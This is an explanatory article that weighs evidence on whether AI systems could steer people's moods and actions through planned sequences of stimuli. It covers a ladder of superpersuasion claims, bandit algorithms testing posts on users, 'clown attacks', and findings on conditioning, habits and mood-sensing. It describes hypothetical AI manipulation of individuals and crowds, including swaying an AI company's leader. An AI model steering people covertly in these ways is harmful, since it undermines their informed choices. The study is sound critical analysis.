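# Can AI steer human behaviour through planned sequences of sights, sounds and social signals?

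## What is claimed, and what steering a person would require

Steering a person means choosing stimuli to move that person's mood, opinion or action toward a target set in advance. Parents, teachers, advertisers and campaign managers all attempt it, with mixed success. Some writers on artificial intelligence claim that a machine could do it far better. An AI system would observe a person, predict their responses, and then plan what they see, hear and learn about other people, and in what order, without drugs or surgery. Psychologists had similar hopes long before the necessary computers existed. Versions of the claim range from shifting the average opinion of a crowd to making one particular person perform any movement at all, and evidence for the mild versions does little to support the extreme one.

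### A ladder of claims

A useful scale comes from *Levels of superpersuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Bill Jackson, a blogger with an interest in robotics. "Superpersuasion" is the forum's word for persuasion beyond what any human can manage. Jackson wrote the post in a day at Inkhaven, a residency whose members publish something every day for a month. The post most likely dates from November 2025 or April 2026, the two months when Inkhaven ran, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026).

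The ladder has five rungs. On the first, an AI system persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman, a level Jackson thinks existing systems have already reached. On the second, it persuades as well as ordinary people do. On the third, it matches a charismatic leader, who can give followers goals they would never otherwise have pursued. The fourth rung, "hypnotic", has two parts: 4a is leader-grade persuasion fitted to each of many people at once, and 4b is getting someone to do certain things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible from outside. The fifth is arbitrary behavioural control, the claim that some sequence could make a given person perform any action the body is capable of. Jackson's example is a burst of dial-up noise after which your arm moves one inch to the left.

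Jackson would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible, and very surprised if the top rung were. He also has doubts about 4a, because advertisers and religions already divide their audiences into types, and he suspects that going from a hundred or so types to tailoring for each individual would add little.

His rungs measure the persuader's power. To judge experiments, it helps to sort the claims by whose behaviour changes and how far it departs from what they would have done anyway.

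| Claim | What would have to happen | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the average of a crowd | More people in a large group take the target view than would have taken it otherwise; nobody chooses which people | Any of the lower rungs; 4a if the shift is huge |
| Persuading a willing person | Someone already open to the idea, or with something to gain from it, agrees | Subhuman to charismatic leader |
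| Getting an out-of-character act | A chosen person does something he or she would normally refuse to do | 4b |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | A chosen person performs whatever action the planner names | The top |

People who make public claims often leave it unclear which of these they mean. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called trevor1 wrote that some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words should be able to convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could generate it. That is a bold claim, but it concerns a crowd, since it could leave up to 70% of readers unmoved and doesn't identify in advance who would be convinced. The News International's *Elon Musk says superintelligent AI could 'one-shot' humans* quotes Musk's prediction that "so many people" will "get one-shotted"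 by superpersuasive machines, perhaps including himself. His post predicts a single decisive exchange but leaves open what the victims would do afterwards. By contrast, Jackson quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. All three could be right, because a text could win over a third of its readers on animal welfare even if no text could make Caplan kill himself.

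Influence that falls well short of arbitrary control can also be dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, argues that people already form intense attachments to current chatbots, that a modest improvement would win over many more, and that a system able to sway the head of one AI company might not need to persuade the public. If that is right, weaker forms of influence deserve attention in their own right, and refuting arbitrary control would not settle whether steering is harmful.

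### What counts as a stimulus

A stimulus is anything that reaches a person through the ordinary senses, such as an image, a sound, a message, a reward or the apparent behaviour of other people. In a stimulus sequence, the planner chooses each stimulus for its effect on how the person will respond to later ones, as when a fundraiser chats about the weather before mentioning money. Drugs do not count, and neither do implanted electrodes or magnetic and ultrasonic stimulation of the brain, which act on nerve cells directly instead of through the senses. A flickering light that alters the rhythm of brain activity does count, because it enters through the eyes.

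The exclusion removes some of the most striking evidence offered for the strong claim. Jackson mentions experiments in which researchers triggered or suppressed seizures in rats by activating specific neurons. They had to put proteins into the brain that made those neurons sensitive to light, and then shine light on the exposed tissue. Such experiments help answer whether someone with direct access to a brain can put it into a chosen state, but not whether any picture or sentence could produce that state.

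Steering is a broader idea than manipulation. In their survey of definitions, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite Carroll and colleagues, who identify four aspects of AI manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Steering requires only a target and a choice of stimuli. A running coach's app that times its encouragement to keep a client training steers the client openly and for the client's own good. The European Commission used a different criterion for manipulation. It proposed banning AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision", and the EU included a version of that ban in its AI Act of 2024. Many experiments that no one would call manipulative are relevant to whether steering is feasible, because a method that works on consenting volunteers may also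 work on people who have not consented.

### From a science of behaviour to behavioural data

The American psychologist John B. Watson founded behaviourism, the study of behaviour through observable stimuli and responses, without appeal to inner life. In 1913 he declared that psychology's theoretical goal was to predict and control behaviour. In the 1920s he boasted that if he could raise a dozen healthy infants in a world he designed, he could train any one of them to become a doctor, a lawyer or a thief. He conceded in the same passage that he was going beyond his facts. His claim also assumed that he would control the children's whole environment for years, starting at birth.

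B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the next generation, extended the ambition to whole societies. *Bill Jackson's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, collects Skinner's statements from 1971. In a television interview, Skinner cited Hitler's Germany as proof that punishment can control people, then asked whether a culture that relies on punishment can ever win allies. He expected better methods of control to arrive whatever anyone thought of them, so he wanted well-meaning people to develop them first. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, published the same year, he warned that a culture which prizes freedom and dignity above its own survival may lose out to one that does not. Skinner used the term counter-control for how people respond to being controlled, by refusing, leaving or striking back. He saw some value in it, and in a passage reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Skinner's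 One Ring To Rule Culture*, he complained that people's preference for inconspicuous control had left those who could exert "constructive countercontrol" with only weak measures.

By Jackson's account the weapon never arrived. He holds that nobody became able to control human behaviour much more strongly than Skinner's contemporaries could in 1971, and he blames a shortage of data. An experimenter can sample one animal's behaviour in a box thousands of times. A society has vastly more possible states, and nobody can rerun it. Jackson admits that he is more or less asserting this explanation, but he has a suggestive parallel. In 1957 Skinner argued that reinforcement, meaning consequences that make an action more likely to recur, could account for language, and in 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote a famously destructive review. Jackson thinks that large language models, the programs behind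 today's chatbots, have since weakened Chomsky's objection by producing new sentences after training on enormous amounts of text. On this reading Skinner's idea was sound in principle and useless with the data of his day. (How far training on text resembles the reinforcement of a child is open to dispute, so the parallel shows less than it might seem to.)

*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a 2023 essay, argues that if a lack of data was the bottleneck, technology companies have removed it. In a clown attack, low-status people are made the most visible champions of an idea so that others avoid it for fear of losing status themselves. The essay puts the probability that such attacks are prevalent above 70%, and treats them as one example of a much larger class of manipulation. This class relies on the multi-armed bandit algorithm, a program that tries several options, records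 which work best, and chooses those more often while still testing the others. Run on a social media feed, such a program could try combinations of posts on millions of users and keep whichever ones change behaviour in the wanted direction, without needing a theory of psychology. Differences in scrolling speed, eye movement or heart rate that are too small to detect in a laboratory sample of fifty students would become usable signals across billions of hours of records. The essay concludes that "powerful human manipulation systems are already very easy to build", and that the burden of proof lies on anyone who thinks human minds are safe.

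The argument doesn't establish how strongly a person can be steered. The essay's claim that opinion can be steered in "measurable directions" means only that an effect can be detected, and with a hundred million users a company can detect an effect too small to matter to any of them. Better data help a company find the best available stimulus, but only experiments on people can show how strong that stimulus is. The author also concedes that nobody can know what a bandit algorithm would discover without running it, and that only the largest technology firms and intelligence agencies have enough data to do so. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a companion essay, adds that such research must happen covertly. If so, the absence of public results isn't evidence for or against the claim.

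The clown-attacks essay borrowed the term "zero day" from computer security, where it means a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. One commenter replied that people are "far more robust than software". A zero-day flaw in an operating system can give an attacker control of the entire machine, while the commenter's human example was junk food, which gets people to eat perhaps 5% more calories a day than they otherwise would. Another reader found the comparison complacent, because religions, parties and nations already hold the loyalty of most people alive, and sometimes lead them to act against their own interests, without exploiting any secret flaw. The two comments concern different rows of the table. Mass loyalties show that crowds can change a great deal over years when families, schools and institutions all push in the same direction. The junk-food comparison is about the effect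 of one stimulus on one person, and the commenter's figure for that effect, though invented, has a plausible order of magnitude.

### The control loop

Engineers who want to steer anything, whether a furnace or an aircraft, describe the problem with a short equation, and it fits people well enough to show what an AI system would need:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), noise)

Here s(t) is the person's state at time t: mood, beliefs, attention, tiredness, memories of what happened a minute ago. The stimulus at that moment is u(t). The function f stands for how the person works, in that it turns the present state and the stimulus into the next state. Noise covers everything the planner neither chose nor foresaw, such as a headache or a phone call from a sister. The planner gives each state a score r, high when the person is near the target and low when far from it, and picks the stimuli u(0), u(1), …,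 u(T−1) that maximise the expected total:

E[ r(s(1)) + r(s(2)) + … + r(s(T)) ]

E means the average over all possible values of the noise. A planner that maximises the total score may accept a poor score now for a better one later, which distinguishes a planned sequence from a series of individually attractive messages.

Steering a person requires a planner, which is a program that searches for good sequences of stimuli, and a channel, such as a screen, a headset or a chat window, through which u reaches the person. The planner cannot observe s directly, so it has to estimate it from outward signs such as words, clicks, facial expression and pulse. Nobody can write down f either, so the planner needs a response model, which predicts what the person will do next from past stimuli and past actions. The effect also has to persist. If s drifts back to where it started once the stimuli stop,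 the planner must keep going indefinitely or reach the person at exactly the right moment.

In TIME's *The Dangers of AI Personalization*, two psychologists of persuasion describe part of this list. What they call "deep tailoring" requires a machine to learn a person's core psychology and then produce messages that fit it. They think AI is close to doing both, and cite evidence that programs can infer personality from Facebook posts with reasonable accuracy. Their account covers reading the person and producing the message, but not the sequence or the persistence. Inferring a personality trait with reasonable accuracy also falls well short of knowing what someone will do at a particular time.

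*Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive AI systems* presents the risk as too little studied, but it also lists three properties of human minds that hinder steering, each of which corresponds to part of the equation. Minds are heterogeneous, so every person has a different f, and a model fitted to one person, or to the average of a million, may fail on the next. Minds are also stochastic, which is the noise term, and only partly observable, so the planner works from a guess about s. Counter-control enters through f as well, because a person who notices the steering may respond to the same stimulus in the opposite way. They may also close the laptop, which removes u altogether.

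### Open-loop and closed-loop steering

An open-loop system, such as a film or a billboard, fixes the whole sequence beforehand. A closed-loop system picks each stimulus after observing the last response, as a chatbot does when it reads a reply before composing its next message. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) groups the used-car salesman with the billboard and contrasts both with the adaptive chatbot. But the salesman is also a closed-loop system, because he watches the customer's face and changes his pitch. The chatbot's advantages over him are memory, privacy and the number of people it can talk to at once.

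An invented example shows how much closing the loop can help. Suppose a person can be wary or trusting and starts out wary, and the planner can choose between two stimuli, a request and small talk. A request wins agreement 10% of the time from a wary person and 40% of the time from a trusting one, and a refusal leaves the person's state unchanged. Small talk never wins agreement, but it makes a wary person trusting half the time and leaves a trusting person trusting.

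With two moves, asking twice succeeds 19% of the time. Small talk followed by one request succeeds 25% of the time, even though small talk alone never counts as a success. With three moves, the best fixed plan is small talk followed by two requests, which succeeds 41.5% of the time. A closed-loop planner, which can see whether the small talk worked, would succeed 44.5% of the time. It would make two requests if the small talk worked, and otherwise try small talk again before making one request.

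So planning ahead gained six percentage points in the two-move case, and watching the person gained three more in the three-move case. If the planner's reading of the person is no better than a coin toss, but it still acts on that reading as if it were accurate, the success rate falls to 37%, below that of the fixed plan. Closed-loop steering is therefore better only if the system reads people well enough.

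A system can also be closed-loop for a crowd but open-loop for each person in it. Suppose a bandit algorithm tests posts on a thousand users, then shows the one with the most clicks to the next thousand. It has learned something about the average user, but it chose the post before any of the next thousand had done anything. Much of what the clown-attacks essay describes could work this way. Such a system may become very good at changing a group's average behaviour without becoming any good at steering a particular person.

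### How to read an average effect

Most experiments on steering report an average effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who got the stimulus and people who did not. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups are otherwise similar.

Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are measured in percentage points. If 40% of the comparison group agree with a policy and 50% of those who read a message agree, the effect is 10 percentage points. It is also a 25% increase, since 10 is a quarter of 40, and headlines may use this larger number. Daily Maverick reports that studies have found personalised AI content to be 65% more persuasive than other messages. Readers can't convert that to percentage points without the starting figure. If an ordinary message persuades 4 people in 100, a message that is 65% more persuasive would persuade between 6 and 7.

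If 40% of people agree without reading a message and 50% agree after reading it, the message must have won over at least 10%. It may have won over more. If it won over 30% and put off another 20% who would otherwise have agreed, the total would still rise by 10 points. The same rise could result from winning over anywhere from 10% to 50% of people and putting off anywhere from none to 40%. These percentages can't be used to identify who was won over, because each person either read the message or did not, and nobody can observe the same person in both conditions at the same moment. Even if the message put nobody off, four out of five of those who agree after reading it would have agreed anyway.

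Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way, so the true average effect could plausibly be as low as 4 points or as high as 16.

When the outcome is a score on a scale, such as mood from 0 to 100, researchers often express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the mean. If mood scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a film raises the mean by 5, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the film would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. An effect of 2 standard deviations would raise that to 92%.

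Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four recent experiments on AI persuasion, which together included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and quotes the researchers' finding that AI systems were "reliably more persuasive than expert humans". "Reliably" here describes a comparison of averages over thousands of people, and does not mean that the system could reliably persuade any particular person. To test control over individuals, an experimenter would have to name the person and the action beforehand, deliver the sequence, and compare how often the action followed with how often it would have happened without the sequence.

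## How reward and repetition change behaviour

Psychologists have studied how experience changes behaviour for more than a century, at first mostly in animals. In classical conditioning, a neutral stimulus comes to trigger a reaction because it has repeatedly come just before something that already does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had preceded food. Similarly, someone who has had several painful fillings may tense up in the waiting room at the whine of the dentist's drill. These reactions are involuntary, and neither the dogs nor the patient did anything to bring on the food or the pain.

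In operant conditioning, the consequence depends on what the person does. A child who gets a biscuit after saying "please" says it more often. The end of something unpleasant can also strengthen an action, as when a driver fastens the seat belt to stop the car from beeping. A reward can only strengthen something the person already does, so trainers build new actions through shaping. They reward rough approximations at first and then only closer ones, as when a swimming teacher praises a child for putting their face in the water before they can swim. The learner has to keep taking part, and someone who recognises a reward as bait may refuse it, which is a form of counter-control.

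When an action is rewarded only in certain circumstances, it comes under stimulus control, meaning that the person does it when a particular signal is present and seldom otherwise. For example, people pick up a buzzing phone because a buzz usually means a message. This is one of the closest everyday parallels to triggering an action with a chosen stimulus. But the buzz works because the owner has learned to expect a message, and it only makes picking up the phone more likely, so an owner who is driving or arguing may ignore it.

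### A rule for learning from reward

A short formula describes how expectations change with each reward:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the person expects from a cue or an action, r is the reward they receive, and the arrow means "becomes". The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the error that the person corrects each time.

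Suppose that α is 0.1, the reward is always 1, and the person starts out expecting nothing. The first reward moves V from 0 to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, bringing V to 0.19, and the third adds a tenth of the remaining 0.81, bringing it to 0.271. Because each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the gains shrink, and V passes 0.9 only at the 22nd reward. The person learns nothing new from a reward they fully expect. A planner who keeps giving the same reward can therefore maintain a behaviour, but each repetition strengthens it less than the one before.

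Dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release, seems to carry a signal much like r − V. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague described recordings from the dopamine cells of monkeys that received fruit juice. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, they fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice itself. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. So a reward that was better than expected produced a burst, an expected one produced little change, and a missing one produced a dip. (To explain why the burst moves to the signal, theorists use a longer version of the formula, in which a rise in expected future reward counts as good news in itself.)

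Recordings can't show that the dopamine signal causes learning, but Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013). Rats that already expect sugar after one cue normally learn little about a second cue presented with the first, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. The evidence in people is less direct. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (2006), Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine or one that blocks it. Volunteers given the dopamine-raising drug learned to choose the more profitable of two symbols more often than those given the blocker.

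Researchers still disagree about what the dopamine signal means. Dopamine cells also respond to novelty, threats and movement, which the prediction error, r − V, does not easily explain. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), argued from experiments on mice that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to work out what caused it. Defenders of the prediction-error account replied that it can explain such results if the model includes more of what the animal has learned about the task. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), proposed that dopamine sets something closer to the learning rate, α, than to the error. The formula can still describe learning if one of these rival accounts is right, because psychologists first derived rules of this kind from behaviour.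 But the dispute weakens confident claims that an app works by delivering "hits" of dopamine.

### When the reward stops

Skinner used the term "schedule of reinforcement" for the rule that decides which actions earn a reward. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses. A café loyalty card that makes every tenth coffee free has a fixed ratio, and a slot machine that pays out after an unpredictable number of plays has a variable one. On an interval schedule, some time has to pass before a response can earn another reward, as when someone checks for new email. Animals on fixed schedules tend to pause after each reward, while variable ratios produce fast, steady responses. The same patterns can appear whether a person or a program sets the schedule.

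In most experiments, people and animals also persist longer after rewards stop if they were rewarded intermittently rather than every time. The learning rule predicts the opposite. Suppose one person has been rewarded every time and another half the time, so that their expectations (V) have settled at about 1 and 0.5, and both give up when V falls below 0.25. With α at 0.1, the rule predicts that the first person will try 14 times without reward before giving up, and the second only 7 times.

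People who are rewarded only some of the time tend to keep going longer after the rewards stop, and the usual explanation is that they take longer to notice the change. A vending machine normally delivers every time, so one or two failures are enough to send a customer away. A working slot machine that pays out on one play in ten still has about a 35% chance of producing ten losses in ten plays. A gambler would have to lose 29 times in a row before the streak became less than 5% likely on a working machine. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that people rewarded intermittently have often received a reward after a run of failures and have learned to keep going when disappointed.

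Extinction means withholding the reward until the action fades. In classical conditioning, it means presenting the cue without whatever used to follow it. The formula treats extinction as unlearning. If the rewards stop when V is 0.271, V falls to 0.244, then to 0.220, and eventually to almost nothing. But the old behaviour often comes back. It may return after a rest (spontaneous recovery), after a single free reward, or when the learner leaves the place where extinction happened (renewal). In the standard renewal experiment, a rat learns to press a lever in one box, stops pressing in a second box where the lever earns nothing, and starts again when the experimenter puts it back in the first.

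Mark Bouton, an American psychologist who has studied relapse for decades, argues that extinction leaves the first lesson in place and adds a second that depends heavily on the setting. A patient who has learned to stay calm near a spider in a therapist's office may still panic at one in the cellar. This makes it hard for an AI planner to eliminate an existing behaviour permanently, even when the planner can control the rewards.

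New behaviour can also fail to carry over from one place to another. The room, the time of day and the people nearby are there every time the reward arrives, so they become part of the cue. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment with stale popcorn. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of the stale popcorn than others did there, but not in a meeting room. Similarly, behaviour that an app trains on a screen may not carry over when the person puts the phone down.

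### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers even when the person no longer wants its outcome. Habits matter for steering because a planner that had created one might no longer need to reward the action. Someone may go to the same café every day because the coffee is good, so frequent repetition does not prove that an action is a habit.

Researchers use the devaluation test to tell whether an action is a habit or is done to get a reward. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them, and returns the rat to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new from them. After moderate training, rats press less, which suggests that they were pressing to get the food. After very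 long training, they keep pressing, and researchers count this as a habit.

Only one experiment had shown the same effect of long training in people before de Wit and colleagues reported their own five attempts, which involved 304 participants in total.

| Participants | What they learned to do | Shorter and longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
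| 72 | Press a foot pedal to prevent a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
| 64 | Press keys to win M&Ms or corn chips | One day or three | Participants ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press keys to win M&Ms or popcorn | One day or three | Participants could eat as much of one snack as they liked |

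In all five experiments people adjusted to the change, and longer training did not reliably make them worse at it. In the shock experiment, responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, while those for the other wrist fell by 2%. The noise experiment came close to a statistically significant effect of training, but the most-trained people adjusted no worse than the least-trained. The two snack experiments copied the earlier successful study, published by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. In the larger one, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average during training, against 1,897 for the one-day group, but the extra practice made no measurable difference. The smaller one ended with a speeded test that gave participants 27 chances to press for each snack. They pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

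These failures do not show that people can't form habits. In the main snack tests, participants in both groups still sometimes pressed for food they no longer wanted. The devaluation test also measures a balance between habit and deliberate control, so it can miss a habit that the person has enough attention to override. De Wit and colleagues suggest that distraction or stress might expose such habits, and note that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner. Three days of practice may also have been too little.

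Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test in three experiments. During training, pressing a key when a shape appeared earned coins 60% of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. The researchers then changed the odds so that not pressing earned coins 90% of the time. In the first experiment, participants had practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. After the change, their response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Across the three experiments, extra practice did not make responses more habitual.

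A version of the experiment run on people's own phones had a more positive result. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had 133 people play a game in which they could open an app at any time to look for gold worth real money. The app told some players on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so any gold they found for the rest of that day would be worthless. Each visit still carried a small cost. By the study's statistical model, visits fell by about 88% in the group with short training and by 73 to 77% in the two groups with long training.

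Players who trained longer made more pointless visits, as habit theory predicts, although even they made far fewer than before. The researchers had designed a score to measure how far each person adjusted, and its average was almost the same after short training (0.47) as after long training (0.45). An exploratory analysis suggested that some of the long-trained players had formed a habit and others had not. If so, a planner using this method could expect some players to form a habit but would not know in advance which ones.

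A cue can sometimes influence a choice even when the outcome has lost its appeal. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A stimulus they had learned to associate with popcorn made them more likely to press the popcorn key, and this kind of effect seems to persist when people no longer want the food. Without such a stimulus, the same people adjusted their choices.

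### How long habits take outside the laboratory

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour and carry it out every day for 12 weeks in the same situation. One example was eating a piece of fruit with lunch. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the behaviour felt, using statements such as "I do without thinking", for a score between 0 and 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

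y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is the score on day x, a is the level at which it flattens out, b is the total rise from the start, and c sets the speed of the rise. The curve has the same shape as the one the learning rule produces, with gains that start large and then shrink. At the median c of 0.042, a person closes about 4% of the remaining gap to a each day.

Participants took a median of 66 days to get 95% of the way to the plateau, with individual times ranging from 18 to 254 days. Only 39 people's scores fitted the curve well enough to count, and times longer than the 84-day study are extrapolations. Missing a single day lowered the next score by an average of only 0.29 points. The well-known 66-day figure rests on a small sample's reports of how their own behaviour felt. In 2023, Peer Community in Registered Reports' *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed* recorded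 provisional acceptance of a plan by de Wit and other researchers to repeat the study with 800 people at several sites. A review of 20 studies with 2,601 participants, described in ZME Science's *It doesn't actually take 21 days to build a habit*, also found a time of around two months.

Although the volunteers had picked behaviours they wanted to adopt, about half did not repeat them consistently enough to form a habit. A planner would presumably find it harder to instil a behaviour the person had not chosen.

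In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used more than 12 million records of gym attendance and 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals instead of self-reports. For each person, a program learned which circumstances, such as the day of the week, best predicted the behaviour. The researchers counted a habit as formed when the person's behaviour stopped becoming more predictable. That took about six months on average for the gym and a few weeks for hand-washing, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. Buyalskaya told Caltech that some hospital workers may already have had the habit when recording began, in which case a few weeks would be an underestimate.

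Predictability is also a looser standard than the devaluation test, because someone whose only free evening is Monday will go to the gym predictably even without a habit. Still, the study found that the most predictable gymgoers responded least to a programme meant to increase their attendance. This suggests that people with strong routines are easier to predict but harder to steer with a new incentive.

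### Changing what people like

Repeated exposure can increase liking without any reward. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented written characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. Participants gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's review of 208 such experiments, *Exposure and Affect* (1989), found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. However, *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (2017), by Montoya, Horton and colleagues, found that liking rises at first and then falls as the repetitions continue.

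The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Exposure Effects in the Classroom* (1992), Moreland and Beach had four similar-looking women attend 0, 5, 10 or 15 sessions of a university course without talking to the students. At the end of term, the students rated the women who had attended more sessions as more attractive. Most experimenters collect ratings soon after the last exposure, so there is less evidence about how long the liking lasts.

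Evaluative conditioning changes how much people like something by pairing it with something pleasant or unpleasant, as when an advertiser places a car beside a smiling family. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues combined 214 studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010) and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen rating from the more favourable condition would be higher than one from the other condition about 64% of the time. The effect was stronger when people knew which things had been paired and weaker when the pleasant or unpleasant image appeared too briefly to see, which counts against the idea that hidden pairings are the most powerful. Showing the item alone afterwards also weakened the effect. In *The Persistence of Classically Conditioned Brand Attitudes* (1998), Grossman and Till still detected an effect three weeks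 after the pairings.

Cue-approach training has the best evidence of lasting change. In *Changing value through cued approach* (2014), Schonberg, Bakkour and colleagues showed people pictures of snacks one at a time. A tone accompanied about a quarter of the pictures, and participants had to press a button quickly when they heard it. Later they chose between pairs of snacks they had initially valued about equally, only one of which had come with the tone. When they liked both, they picked the one with the tone about 60 to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. After the longest training, a preference remained two months later. In *The Cue-Approach Task as a general mechanism for long-term non-reinforced behavioral change* (2018), Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues extended the method to faces and abstract patterns in ten samples with 255 people, and still found effects one to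 six months after training. The training did not work for unpleasant images. A planner could use it to sway a choice between two things someone likes about equally, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to make people choose something they dislike.

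## Reading a person's state and predicting the response

No instrument measures mood directly, so researchers ask people to rate their mood several times a day, usually on a phone, and test whether a program can infer the ratings from outward signs. The accuracy of a mood sensor therefore means its agreement with what people report. A chatbot can get the same information by asking, if the user answers honestly.

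### Telling people apart and tracking one person

Much of the best-known work on digital traces compares people with one another. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, predicted personality from Facebook "likes". Their program's scores correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgments. Because personality hardly changes from week to week, knowing it might help a planner choose a style of message, but not when to send it.

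A person's writing can also help predict a diagnosis of depression. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues analysed the posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Their program used only posts from before the diagnosis. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, it identified the diagnosed patient about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

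A signal that helps distinguish between people can mislead about changes in one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, for example, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying. People who seldom leave home may be more depressed on average than people who go out a lot, but a day at home may not be a sign of depression in a particular person, who may be enjoying a quiet Sunday.

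Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) tested text in this second way in *Does counting emotion words on online social networks provide a window into people's subjective experience of emotion?* They found no evidence that the number of emotional words in people's Facebook posts was related to how those people said they felt. Human judges who read the posts did better, so the posts contained some information that word-counting missed. Modern language models may recover some of that information.

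Phones provide a fuller record. In *MoodScope* (2013), LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues followed 32 people for two months and estimated their moods from their calls, messages, app use, browsing and location. A model trained on everyone's data was 66% accurate, and one trained on the individual's own data eventually reached 93%. Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues tried to repeat this with 27 people in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016). Their personal models got 55 to 76% of mood ratings right, which was worse than naive guesses that ignored the phone data. Most people's moods usually stay near their normal level, so a program can score well by always predicting that level, even though it would miss the unusual moods a planner would most want to detect.

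Small samples can also make a sensor seem more accurate than it is. Müller, Chen and colleagues, in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples* (2021), used location data to identify depressed people. Given one person who was depressed and one who wasn't, their method ranked the two correctly 82% of the time among 57 students, but only 57% of the time in a sample of 5,262 people from across the United States.

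### Voice, face and body

Programs that read emotion from speech usually learn from recordings that listeners have rated. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, predicted how pleasant or unpleasant speakers in podcasts sounded. Their predictions scored 0.64 for agreement with listeners' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nobody asked the speakers how they felt, so a salesperson who convincingly faked cheerfulness would presumably be counted as cheerful.

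This difficulty is worse for faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people do not reliably show a given emotion with a given expression. Adults scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or after hearing a bad joke. Expressions also vary with culture and situation.

As an invented example, suppose a camera detects scowls perfectly and its user is angry 5% of the time. The user scowls 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 moments, the camera would detect 15 angry scowls and about 48 other scowls, so a scowl would mean anger only 24% of the time. The camera would also miss 70% of the angry moments.

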